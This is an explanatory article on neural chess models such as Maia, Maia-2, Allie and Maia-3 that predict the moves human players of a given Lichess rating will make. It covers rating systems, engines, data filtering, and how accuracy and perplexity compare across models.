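# Chess models that imitate players of a given rating or a single player

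## Chess ratings, engines and the task of predicting a human move

Human move prediction in chess is the task of estimating which move a person will play in a given position, whether or not it is a good one. Ordinary chess engines are instead built to find the strongest move they can. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020) began the present line of work by introducing Maia, a set of neural networks trained on games between people on the free chess site Lichess. Each network imitated players within a narrow range of skill. Later models take a player's skill as an input, and some imitate the play of a single account. All of these models depend on chess ratings, which existed long before them, and most borrow from engines that others built to win.

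### Ratings

A rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from past results. Most systems in use descend from the one that Arpad Elo devised for the US Chess Federation. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If two players are rated 1950 and 1750, the stronger one's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, uses the same example and offers an explanation for the 400. The US federation already sorted its members into classes 200 points wide, and Elo seems to have wanted a one-class advantage to mean a 75% score. The exact gap for 75% is about 191 points. The conversion table from FIDE (2023), the international federation,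 gives 0.75 for gaps of 189 to 197 points and 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206.

The expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw, so different mixes of results can give the same score. A favourite with an expected score of 0.76 might win 76 games in a hundred and lose 24, or win 52 and draw 48. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, compared the Elo formula with about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated at least 2000 and found it largely accurate. Its main omission was White's advantage from moving first, worth about 35 rating points.

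After a game, each player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings respond. FIDE uses K = 20 for most established adult players below 2400. With K = 20, the 1750 player gains about 15 points for beating the 1950 player, who would have gained only about 5 for winning.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 300 points to everyone in a pool of players would change no prediction, so a rating has meaning only within the pool that produced it. In March 2024, FIDE raised every rating between 1000 and 2000 in a single step. According to the University at Buffalo notes, a rating of 1000 became 1400 and a rating of 1500 became 1700.

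Maia and its successors use Lichess ratings. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* warns that these are not directly comparable with ratings from FIDE or the commercial site Chess.com. New Lichess players start at 1500 and the median stays close to that, so "a 1500 player" in this literature means someone near the middle of the Lichess pool. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, 5% of players there were below 1000 and 10% were above 2000. Lichess players have a separate rating for each speed of game.

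Lichess computes its ratings with Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo's system. Glickman (2000), who designed Glicko-2, objected in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* that Elo's method treats all ratings as equally precise. Glicko-2 keeps a measure of uncertainty for each rating, which grows when a player's results are erratic and shrinks as they settle. A newcomer and a veteran may both be rated 1500, but the newcomer's rating is much less certain. Ratings are therefore good but somewhat noisy labels for training a model.

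### Stockfish and Leela

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. The best engines have ratings above 3600, while only 13 people had ever reached 2800 on FIDE's list when the Buffalo notes appeared. Engine and FIDE ratings are not exactly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter. Models of human play are usually compared with two engines.

Stockfish combines an evaluation with a search. The evaluation scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. The search tries the available moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work by dropping a line as soon as it cannot affect the final choice.

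Stockfish's evaluation has changed a good deal since the first Maia paper. The version that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested evaluated positions using rules handwritten by chess experts. In August 2020, the developers announced a neural network as an alternative in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, and they dropped the handwritten rules altogether in Stockfish 16.1. Stockfish still relies on fast calculation, and Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware.

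Leela Chess Zero (Lc0, or Leela) is a volunteer project that reproduces AlphaZero, the program DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for the Stockfish of the day, but made up for this by being much better at selecting which positions to examine. It selected them using a neural network with two outputs, described in Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is the expected result, which AlphaZero expressed as a number from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

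A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores the position by repeated visits. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

where Q is the average value of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of visits it has had, N_total is the number of visits to the position as a whole, and c is a constant. A move that the policy favours gets early visits. As N grows the second term shrinks, and the move keeps attracting visits only if the positions behind it turn out well. When the visits run out, the engine plays the move that received the most.

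The network learns from games the engine plays against itself, beginning with random moves, and uses no human games. Training adjusts the policy towards the moves the search preferred and the value towards the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training data. *Road to Perfection* (2021) records that Leela passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020.

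The two designs have since become more similar. Stockfish 19 learned its evaluation from positions that a Leela network had rescored. Leela won tournaments against Stockfish after adopting the network design that *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) also used to predict human moves. The same design can do both because its policy assigns a probability to each move before any search. A policy trained on human games instead of self-play estimates how likely people are to play each move.

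### From an evaluation to a blunder

Centipawns are a poor measure of human error, because the same loss can decide a game or hardly affect it. Engine scores therefore need translating into chances of winning. Lichess publishes the curve it uses, based on games between players with ratings around 2300. For a score of c centipawns it simplifies to

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

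A move that loses 300 centipawns in an equal position lowers the player's winning chance from 50% to about 25%. If the player is 1,000 centipawns ahead, the same loss lowers it only from about 97.5% to 93%.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built their conversion directly from the games by rounding Stockfish's scores to the nearest 10 centipawns and counting how often players with each score went on to win. They then defined a blunder as a move that lowers the mover's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, which is the definition used from here on. On the Lichess curve, a player in an equal position blunders by losing about 110 centipawns, while a player who is 1,000 ahead has to lose about 470. The two curves come from different games, so a borderline move can count as a blunder on one but not the other. Both also rely on the engine's evaluation of the position, so a move that only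 a very strong opponent could punish still counts as a blunder, even if nobody at the player's own level would have noticed.

### Predicting the recorded move

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. In chess it takes a simple form. Each training example consists of a position from a real game and the move that the player made there, and the network learns to give that move a high probability. This is supervised learning, the same kind of training that teaches a network to label photographs, with the human move as the label. For N examples, with position s_i and recorded move m_i, the loss to be minimised is

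$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(m_i \mid s_i)$$

where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and p_θ for the probabilities it outputs. The name for this quantity is cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, a recorded move to which the network gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 5% adds 3.0. Maia's training added a second term of equal weight, the squared error in predicting the game's result, which corresponds to the value output in AlphaZero.

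The loss does not depend on whether a move is good. If 100 players meet the same position and 60 take a pawn, 30 retreat and 10 leave their queen to be captured, the loss is lowest when the network gives those moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it learns to predict the mistake as well. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia's successor, Maia-2, as a model that should match human play at a given level, mistakes included. In practice, 100 players seldom meet the same position, since most positions beyond the opening occur only once, so the network has to apply what it learned from similar ones.

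Researchers can imitate players of a particular strength by training a model only on games from one rating band, usually 100 points wide. Alternatively, they can give the network the player's rating r_i as an input, so that the probability of a move becomes p_θ(m_i | s_i, r_i). They usually score both kinds of model by move-matching accuracy and perplexity. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played, and perplexity depends on the probability the model gave to the human's move.

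McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg contrast the question engine programmers ask, "What move should be played?", with their own, "What move will a human at this skill level play?" *Introducing Maia* (Maia Chess, 2020), on the project's website, gives a position where the answers differ. White was well ahead and pushed a pawn to b6, attacking the black queen. The move is tempting but bad, because the queen can capture on c5 and erase most of White's advantage. White should have captured on a6. The push is an error by an engine's standard, but a model of weaker players should predict it, and the Maia networks for ratings from 1100 to 1400 did.

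For years, chess sites have weakened engines so that ordinary players have a chance against them, mostly by limiting how far ahead the engines search. This is not enough for imitation, which requires an engine to make the same decisions as a human player, because a weakened engine can lose as often as a player rated 1100 but in quite different ways.

There was also a more basic doubt about whether weak play has any pattern to learn, though Maia's success at matching players in particular rating bands suggests that it does. Weak play could have been strong play with random blunders mixed in, more of them at 1100 than at 1900. A model of 1100-rated players would then have had little to learn beyond how often they blunder, because random blunders are unpredictable.

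### Why chess

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted to study individual human decisions, and they gave three reasons for choosing chess. First, computers had definitively surpassed the best human players by 2005, so the strength of chess programs need not limit how strong a player a model can imitate. Second, chess sites record the position, the move and the time taken for each decision, and people played more than a billion games online in 2019. Third, the players range from beginners to world champions, and ratings measure how strong each one is.

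Medicine, law, hiring and lending, which the same paper mentions as fields where this kind of modelling might matter, tend to have less complete records of what a person knew when deciding, and they have no measure of skill as precise as a chess rating. Chess is therefore a favourable case, so a failure there is hard to excuse, and a method that works may depend on data that other fields cannot supply. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also noted that a rating describes skill along a single dimension, and suggested that closer modelling might reveal differences between players with the same rating. Work on several of the later models follows that suggestion.

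### The models in order

The dates up to 2025 come from Monroe and colleagues. Maia4All is the model in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), and the last entry is named after *Matilda* (2026).

| Date | Model |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Maia |
| 2021 | Player identification from games |
| 2022 | Individual Maia models |
| 2024 | Maia-2 |
| 2025 | Allie |
| July 2025 | Maia4All |
| May 2026 | Maia-3 |
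| June 2026 | Matilda |

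## Choosing the games and scoring the predictions

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) counts about 5.2 billion games in the public Lichess archives for 2013 to 2023. Researchers who model human play use only a fraction of them, partly because many moves were played from memory or in haste and reveal little about how players of a given strength choose moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set out filtering rules in 2020, and most later teams have used modified versions of them.

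### Which games and moves to keep

Each player on Lichess starts with a fixed amount of time for the whole game and loses if it runs out. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded Bullet games (one minute per player) and HyperBullet games (30 seconds), in which players often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. They pooled Blitz (3 to 8 minutes), Rapid (8 to 15) and Classical (longer) games. Because Lichess rates each speed separately, the same rating can stand for different strengths in the pooled data. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that a player rated 1800 in Rapid is considerably weaker than one rated 1800 in Blitz. They used only Rapid games, as a compromise between quality of play and quantity of data. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie, the model in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, only on Blitz games, and Monroe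 and colleagues did the same with Maia-3.

A game entered the 2020 data only if both players' ratings fell in the same 100-point band, such as 1200 to 1299, so each band contains only moves played against opponents of similar strength. The rule excludes uneven games, but people may well play differently against someone much stronger or weaker. Tang and colleagues wanted Maia-2 to learn these differences, so they dropped the rule and over-sampled uneven games.

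The first 10 plies of each game (five moves by each player) are also excluded, because players have memorised many of these moves and a model can score well on them by memorising too. Siu and Istead tested ChessGPT-base, a language model trained on chess material. It predicted 80% of the moves in opening positions when the prompt named the opening, but only 43% of the moves in a set of ordinary Blitz games. Monroe and colleagues exclude the opening from their tests but keep it in training.

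The 2020 test sets also omit any move made with under 30 seconds left, on the grounds that players may then move at random. The training sets omit everything after either player first drops below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that these moves are random. Dziwniel and Lu trained a model on games that included time scrambles, without giving it clock information. It matched 54.2% of moves when players had more than half their time left, and 56.6% when they had less than 5%. But time trouble comes mostly late in the game, when moves may be easier to predict for other reasons.

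Players make worse moves when they are short of time. In Dziwniel and Lu's data, they lost an average of 60 centipawns per move with plenty of time and 136 with almost none. The model without a clock could not reproduce that decline, and in the most severe time trouble its moves were about 15 centipawns better than people's. The 30-second rule therefore removes some noise, but also a regular part of online chess.

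Researchers assign whole games to training or testing. Consecutive positions share most of their pieces, the same two players and the same result, so training a network on one position and testing it on the next would inflate its score. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also separated the data by date, training on games up to November 2019 and testing on games from December. This overlap between positions also affects margins of error, because 50 positions from one game carry less information than 50 from different games. Dziwniel and Lu allow for this by treating the game as the unit of analysis when they compare their model with Maia-3.

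### The 2020 test sets and the common Blitz set

Zhang and colleagues built a new test set from 2022 games, and Monroe and colleagues reused it, so Maia, Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 all have scores on the same positions. The test set follows the 2020 rules on openings and time trouble but differs in other ways.

| | 2020 test sets | Common Blitz set |
|---|---|---|
| Date of games | December 2019 | 2022 |
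| Speeds | Blitz, Rapid and Classical | Blitz |
| Ratings | Nine separate bands, 1100 to 1900 | Roughly equal numbers of games per 100 points |
| Size | 10,000 games and about 500,000 positions per band | 18,000 games and 884,049 positions |

Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because the speed of the games and the mix of strengths both affect how predictable the moves are. On the common set, the original Maia networks score 51.6%, even with the closest network chosen for each rating. Maia-3 reached 57.1% on the same positions, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. The gain would appear to be only 4.2 points if Maia-3 were compared with the highest accuracy that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg list for a Maia network, which is 52.9%, on players rated in the 1900s.

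The method of averaging also affects the reported accuracy. Tang and colleagues report an accuracy of 53.25% for Maia-2 on positions from the 2020 test sets. That figure gives equal weight to three groups of players, although more than half of the positions came from the weakest group and only 8% from the strongest. Weighting every position equally would give about 52.8%.

Dziwniel and Lu measured the effect of the filters by testing Maia-3 on games from May 2026. With the usual filters, it matched 57.46% of moves. When they restored the openings and time scrambles of Blitz games, which made up 29% of the Blitz positions, it matched 57.04%. It matched 55.45% on the full set, which also included Bullet and Rapid games. Part of that last drop must come from Maia-3 having trained only on Blitz.

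Even scores on nominally the same test set can differ. Allie matched 55.7% of moves in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation and 56.4% in Siu and Istead's. This 0.7-point gap is larger than the 0.2 points that Zhang and colleagues gained by adding search. Small differences between models mean little unless one team has tested both in the same way.

### Giving every strength equal weight

Most Lichess games involve players near the middle of the rating range. Because the training loss is an average over examples, a network trained on all the games would mostly learn to predict those players. To correct for this, researchers take similar numbers of games from each rating level and leave out the surplus.

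Monroe and colleagues divide the rating range into 22 bins. Twenty of them cover 100 points each, from 600 to 2600, and the other two cover ratings below 600 and above 2600. They assign each game to a bin by its players' average rating. From each chunk of 20,000 games in the archive, they take up to 10 games per bin, so they keep at most 220 games per chunk.

Tang and colleagues instead balanced pairs of rating bands, allowing up to 20 games per pairing in each chunk. They went through 5.14 billion games and kept 169 million. Rare pairings were still underrepresented, with only 228,477 games between a player below 1100 and one at 2000 or above, compared with 4.7 million between two players below 1100.

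Discarding so many games can make a model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that halving Allie's training data lowered its accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, while doubling the network's size raised it by only 0.3. Resampling also cannot fill a rating range in which no games were played. Siu and Istead note that Lichess did not allow ratings below 600 until March 2023, when it lowered the minimum to 400, so no earlier game can fall into Maia-3's lowest bin.

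The common test set has the same difficulty at the top. Zhang and colleagues balanced it by rating, but it contains only 205 positions at ratings above 2850. Monroe and colleagues estimate the resulting margin of error at over 7 percentage points. The true margin may be larger, because the set averages about 49 positions per game, so those 205 could come from four or five games. Monroe and colleagues added positions from August and September 2025 games to the sparse intervals between 550 and 2950 so that they could compare models across the whole range. This brought the total to 1,087,778 positions. They still use the original set for overall scores.

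### Accuracy and perplexity

No model can reach a move-matching accuracy of 100%, because players of the same strength choose different moves in the same position. CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, adds that even one player might choose differently if they saw the same position twice. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weaker players.

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the cross-entropy loss that training minimises, computed on the test positions. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely moves. The 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3 has a loss of 1.387, which gives a perplexity of 4.0.

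Suppose that in some position, 50% of players at a given level choose move A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A perfect model gives the moves those probabilities. Its top choice is A, so its accuracy is 50%. Its perplexity is 1/(0.5^0.5 × 0.3^0.3 × 0.2^0.2), or about 2.8. If the model samples its move from these probabilities, it matches a randomly chosen player only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), even though it reproduces the population's distribution of moves exactly. The table compares the perfect model with two flawed ones.

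| Model | Probabilities of A, B and C | Accuracy | Perplexity | Matches when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | 2.8 | 38% |
| Overconfident | 98%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 10.1 | 49.5% |
| Nearly right, wrong top choice | 39%, 41%, 20% | 30% | 2.9 | 35.8% |

The overconfident model is as accurate as the perfect one, but an opponent that sampled from it would play A almost every time. Half of the real players choose other moves, to which the model assigns very low probabilities. The third model's probabilities are close to the true ones, yet its accuracy is 20 points lower because it puts B slightly ahead of A. A model can maximize accuracy by predicting the most common move, but reproducing human variety requires the right probabilities for all the moves. Perplexity, like the training loss, is lowest when those probabilities are right.

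Siu and Istead also report expected accuracy, the average probability that a model gives to the recorded move. This equals how often the model would match the recorded move if it sampled from its probabilities. Allie's expected accuracy on Blitz games is 44.1%, while its top choice matches the recorded move 56.4% of the time. Expected accuracy is also flawed, because it can reward overconfidence. The overconfident model in the table scores more than 11 points higher than the perfect one. UniMaia-Aux, a version of Siu and Istead's model with extra training on clock data, usually has higher expected accuracy than the original and slightly lower ordinary accuracy. They suggest that its probabilities are closer to the true frequencies. That may be right, but greater confidence alone could also raise expected accuracy, so perplexity would be a better test.

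Tang and colleagues report perplexity because accuracy can understate improvements in a model's probabilities. Maia-2 lowered perplexity to 4.07, from 4.67 for the best of the original networks. Accuracy and perplexity can also rank models differently. For players rated up to about 1600, the Maia network trained on the 1100 band was more accurate than the one trained on the 1900 band (51.5% against 48.5%), but its perplexity was worse (5.05 against 4.44). The accuracy and perplexity figures came from different test positions, which may explain some of the reversal.

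*Learning to Imitate with Less* uses both scores for models of individual players, although neither is a direct measure of style.

### Problems that remain in the data

Some problems survive the filters or come back when researchers relax them. Each should leave a different trace in the results.

| Problem | How it would show |
|---|---|
| Memorised openings | Accuracy is high in the first plies and falls once positions are unfamiliar |
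| Time scrambles | The model plays better than people do when little time is left |
| Undetected engine users | Some players' moves are far too good for their rating and agree closely with an engine |
| Drifting ratings | A model of one band fits a different band best in games from another year |
| One account, several people | A model of the account predicts some sessions much better than others |

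Plotting accuracy by ply can reveal memorised openings, but accuracy also changes during a game for other reasons. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used n-gram models, which predict a move from the few moves before it, and found the lowest accuracy at about 50 plies. The paper attributes this to players having more strategic options in the middle game. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as games went on and jumped near the end. The n-gram models may have lost more accuracy in the middle game because exact move sequences seldom recur there.

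McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg rely on Lichess's anti-cheating measures to exclude engine users. They describe the database as almost entirely genuine human games but don't estimate how many cheats remain. Engine users who escape detection tend to win and gain rating points, so they probably affect the data most in the highest rating bands, which have the fewest games.

The original Maia networks usually predicted moves best in the rating band just above the one they had trained on, even in games from the month after their training data ended. A one-band shift in later games would therefore not be enough to show that the meaning of ratings had drifted.

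Shared accounts should hardly affect a model trained on millions of games, but a model of a single account shared by two people would blend their habits and match neither player. If the two differed in strength, the account's results would be erratic, and the uncertainty in its Glicko-2 rating might help reveal the sharing, but this would not work if they were equally strong.

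## Training a separate model for each rating band

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted a family of models, one for each level of skill. They wanted each model to match human moves often, and to be more accurate on players with its own rating than on weaker or stronger players. Before training any models, they checked whether weakened engines already behaved this way, using their nine test sets, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900.

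### Weakened engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, with search limited to depths from 1 to 15, and found that the versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. At depth 15, the match rate was 5 percentage points higher for 1900-rated players than for 1100-rated players.

Accuracy also depended little on how well each version played. Depth 1 matched more moves than depth 5, and depths 11, 13 and 15 were almost equally accurate although they differ a good deal in strength. The strongest versions were the best predictors for players of nearly every rating, so the best version for predicting an 1100-rated player's moves is far stronger than that player. Maia Chess describes the weakened engine's play as ordinary Stockfish chess with a lot of noise added.

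Another way to weaken Leela is to stop its self-play training early. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took eight versions from different stages of training. Their labels are Leela's internal ratings, which are not comparable with Lichess ratings. The table shows the band that each engine predicted best.

| Engine | Best-predicted band | Accuracy on that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
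| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 1900 | 39.8% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 1900 | 40.6% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 1600 | 1100 | 31.4% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |

The accuracy of the weaker Leela versions barely changed with the players' rating, although it was highest for the weakest players, which resembles the desired pattern. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The weak versions also predicted everyone poorly. Leela 1000 matched barely a quarter of moves even for the players it predicted best.

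Engines did no better at imitating human players in later tests. Tang and colleagues tested three versions of Leela on three broad groups of players, and all three versions matched 40% of moves in the weakest group and 47% to 49% in the strongest. Siu and Istead ran several newer Leela networks, without search, on the public release of the 2020 test data. These networks matched about 43% of moves, so years of improvement in playing strength had not made Leela's moves more human.

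An engine can match a player's results without playing the same moves, because results depend on the total harm done by a player's mistakes, and many different sets of mistakes can do the same total harm.

### The nine networks

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept AlphaZero's general design but replaced the self-play games with human ones. They trained nine networks, each on 12 million games from a single rating band. To cover 2017 through 2019, they drew 20 blocks of 200,000 games from each year. According to the paper, 12 million games are enough to take a Leela network from random moves to superhuman play.

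The networks are small by later standards. Each has six blocks of two convolutional layers, and each layer applies the same 64 small filters at every square of the board. A much larger network, with 24 blocks and 320 filters, was only slightly more accurate and took far more computation to run. The network outputs 73 numbers for each of the 64 squares, one for each way a piece on that square might move. The prediction is the most probable legal move.

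The training program used only about one in 32 positions from each game. It mixed these with positions from many other games so that a batch would not contain many nearly identical positions. Each network trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 1,024 positions, or about 410 million positions.

All nine networks predicted players' moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela tested, on every band from 1100 to 1900. Their accuracy ranged from 46%, when the network for 1900 predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, to 52.9%. The lowest figure is about as high as any Stockfish or Leela version scored on any band.

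### Where each network predicts best

Each network's accuracy peaked at one player rating and fell for ratings above and below it. No family of engines had shown this pattern. The peak was close to the network's training band but usually not in it.

| Network's training band | Best-predicted band | Accuracy on that band |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
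| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Of these five networks, only the one for 1900 was most accurate on its own band, and 1900 was the highest band in the comparison. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested the networks on players rated up to 2500 and report that accuracy declined above 1900. But in Tang and colleagues' test, the 1900 network was slightly more accurate on the strongest group (53.2%) than on the middle one (52.3%), so its accuracy may peak at a rating a little above 1900.

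The peak probably shifts upward because stronger players make more good moves, which are easier to predict than bad ones. This makes any model somewhat more accurate on stronger players. Near a network's own band, its fit to the players changes slowly, so this small gain is enough to move the peak up by a band or two. A second possible cause is that a network's top choice works like a majority vote. It leaves out individual players' lapses, so it may resemble the choice of a slightly better player. CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the project's code repository, notes that the networks play above their training ratings for a similar reason.

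For imitation, it matters less which players a network predicts best than which network best predicts a given group of players. The general advantage of facing stronger players drops out of this second comparison, because all the networks face the same people. Tang and colleagues' figures allow it for three of the networks:

| Players | 1100 network | 1500 network | 1900 network |
|---|---|---|---|
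| Weakest group (up to about 1600) | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% |
| Middle group | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| Strongest group | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% |

The expected network predicts each group best, but the groups are wide, the networks are 400 rating points apart, and the margin in the middle group is only 0.3 points. The evidence supports choosing a network within a few hundred points of a player's rating, but it doesn't show that a player rated 1500 needs the 1500 network rather than the 1400 or 1600 one.

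### How much the band matters

The 1100 network correctly predicts just over 50% of the moves made by 1100-rated players, and the 1900 network predicts 46%. Training on players rated 800 points too high therefore lowers accuracy by a little over 4 percentage points. Stockfish at depth 15 matches about 36% of these players' moves, so most of Maia's advantage over Stockfish on weak players comes from learning from people, and a smaller part comes from learning from people of the right strength.

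The networks' predictions overlap to a similar degree. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted how often pairs of models chose the same move across all the test positions. Among the five Maia networks they list, networks 200 rating points apart agreed 77% to 79% of the time, and the 1100 and 1900 networks agreed 65% of the time. They concluded that the Maia networks form a group of their own, because no Maia network agreed with any engine as often as 65% of the time. But Leela 3200, a superhuman engine, agreed with the 1900 network on 63% of moves, almost as often as the 1100 network did.

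Much of this overlap must come from positions where a good move is easy for beginners and experts alike to find. If an opponent captures a piece and there is an obvious way to recapture, nearly everyone does. The paper measured the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves in each position, and all the models were more accurate where the gap was larger.

When the 1100 and 1900 networks choose the same move, they are both right or both wrong, so the gap of just over 4 points comes entirely from positions where they choose different moves. If they differ in about 35% of positions from 1100-rated games, as they do across the test sets as a whole, the 1100 network must be right about 12 percentage points more often in those positions. An average over all positions therefore understates the effect of skill in the positions where the networks differ.

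Using the wrong network also matters more for strong players than for weak ones. On Tang and colleagues' weakest group, the 1900 network trails the 1100 network by 3 points, but on the strongest group the 1100 network trails by more than 7. Part of this difference is due to the grouping, since the weakest group includes players rated well above 1100. The difference also makes sense because weak players find many of the moves that strong players would make but overlook others that strong players regularly find.

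These results indicate that weak players have preferences of their own that a model can learn. If weak play were just strong play with random blunders mixed in, the 1900 network would predict 1100-rated players at least as well as the 1100 network does, but it predicts them less well. Maia Chess calls this an "1100-rated style" and reports that finding it was a surprise. Much of weak play may still be random, since the gap is 4 points and the 1100 network fails to predict almost half of the moves.

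Some of the disagreement between bands may also be unrelated to skill. Two networks trained separately on the same band would sometimes choose different moves, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg do not report how often. Tang and colleagues found signs of such noise in the Maia networks. The probability of the correct move rose steadily from band to band in only 1% of the positions they sampled, although one would expect it to rise as players improve. The networks might predict that players at one level get a position right, players at the next level blunder, and players at the level above that get it right again. This was the main reason for building a single network that takes the rating as an input.

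### The same idea with sequences of moves

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* also divided players by skill, but used n-gram models. These use only the previous four moves and have no representation of the board, so they can suggest illegal moves. The study divided Lichess players into seven rating groups, from 1000 and below to 2250 and above. It trained one model per group on between half a million and 3 million games from July 2024, then tested every model on 1,000 August games from each group.

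Each model generally had its lowest perplexity on games from its own group, as with Maia. The study then assigned each game to the group whose model gave its moves the highest probability. Using the first 16 plies, this identified the correct group for 31.7% of games, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among seven equal groups. Move sequences alone therefore carry some information about the players' rating group, though much of it may come from their choice of openings.

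Using 100 plies instead of 16 lowered the success rate to 26.8%. In the top group it fell from 43.3% to 15.3%, close to guessing. The study suggests that novices play erratically and that experts depart from common patterns. For experts, a limitation of the method seems a more likely explanation. Models that use the board predict strong players more accurately than weak ones, while an n-gram model has little relevant data once a game leaves familiar sequences.

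The study's headline improvement of "up to 39.1%" comes from comparing two ways of using the same seven models. The first picks the model that best fits the game so far and uses only its predictions. The second, the benchmark, runs all seven models and takes the moves to which any of them assigns the highest probability. The 39.1% is the first method's largest gain over the second when a prediction counts as correct if the human move is among the top three. It is not an accuracy or a gain over Maia. The wording suggests a relative gain, which could mean, for example, a rise from 20% to about 28%.

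When only the top choice counts, the largest gain is 6.6%, and at 50 plies the two methods perform almost equally well. The benchmark is also easy to beat, because it favours whichever model is most confident, even if that model was trained on players of a quite different strength. A stronger test would compare the seven models with one model trained on all the games. Neither this study nor McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's study of Maia reports that comparison, so neither shows how much dividing the data helps.

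### Accuracy on good moves and bad ones

A model could reach 50% accuracy by predicting sensible moves and missing every mistake. To check for this, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted the test positions by how much the human's move lowered the chance of winning, compared with the best move according to Stockfish at depth 15. All the models were less accurate on worse moves. But nearly every Maia network was more accurate than every Leela version at every level of move quality, including serious blunders.

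When a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact move about 25% of the time, according to Maia Chess. A position typically has 20 or more legal moves, so a random guess would be right at most about 5% of the time. Many blunders are therefore moves that tempt large numbers of players for the same reasons. Maia Chess suggests that this could help with training, since a predictable mistake is easier to work on than a random lapse. The other 75% include random lapses and mistakes that a better model might have predicted.

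### Search and earlier positions

Maia predicts moves without search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small Monte Carlo tree search of 10 visits per move, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and longer searches made no further difference. The paper doesn't explain the drop in detail, but one would expect it, because the network's policy estimates what people play, while search shifts the choice towards moves that lead to good results. If many players fall for a trap, a search that finds the trap will shift the prediction away from the move they played. Later researchers found forms of search that improve prediction slightly.

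They also tested giving the network the game's recent history, and this has caused some confusion. The 2020 paper states that Maia receives the 12 plies before the current position, and that this adds about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Yet Monroe and colleagues list Maia as a model that uses no history, and Zhang and colleagues write that it relies solely on the current state of the game. The confusion may come partly from a sentence in the original paper that describes giving the network "the current board position" at test time.

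The evidence favours the original claim that Maia takes recent positions as input as well as the current one. "No history" is correct only for Maia-2. Tang and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote the 2020 paper, report that earlier models took six recent positions as input, and they describe the switch to a single position as a change made in Maia-2. The code also supports this, since CSSLab distributes the Maia networks as Leela network files and converts human games into Leela's training format before training. Siu and Istead list Maia's input as Leela's 112 planes, which are 8-by-8 grids of numbers. Monroe and colleagues explain that 96 of these planes show the pieces in the current position and the seven before it, while the other 16 hold details such as castling rights.

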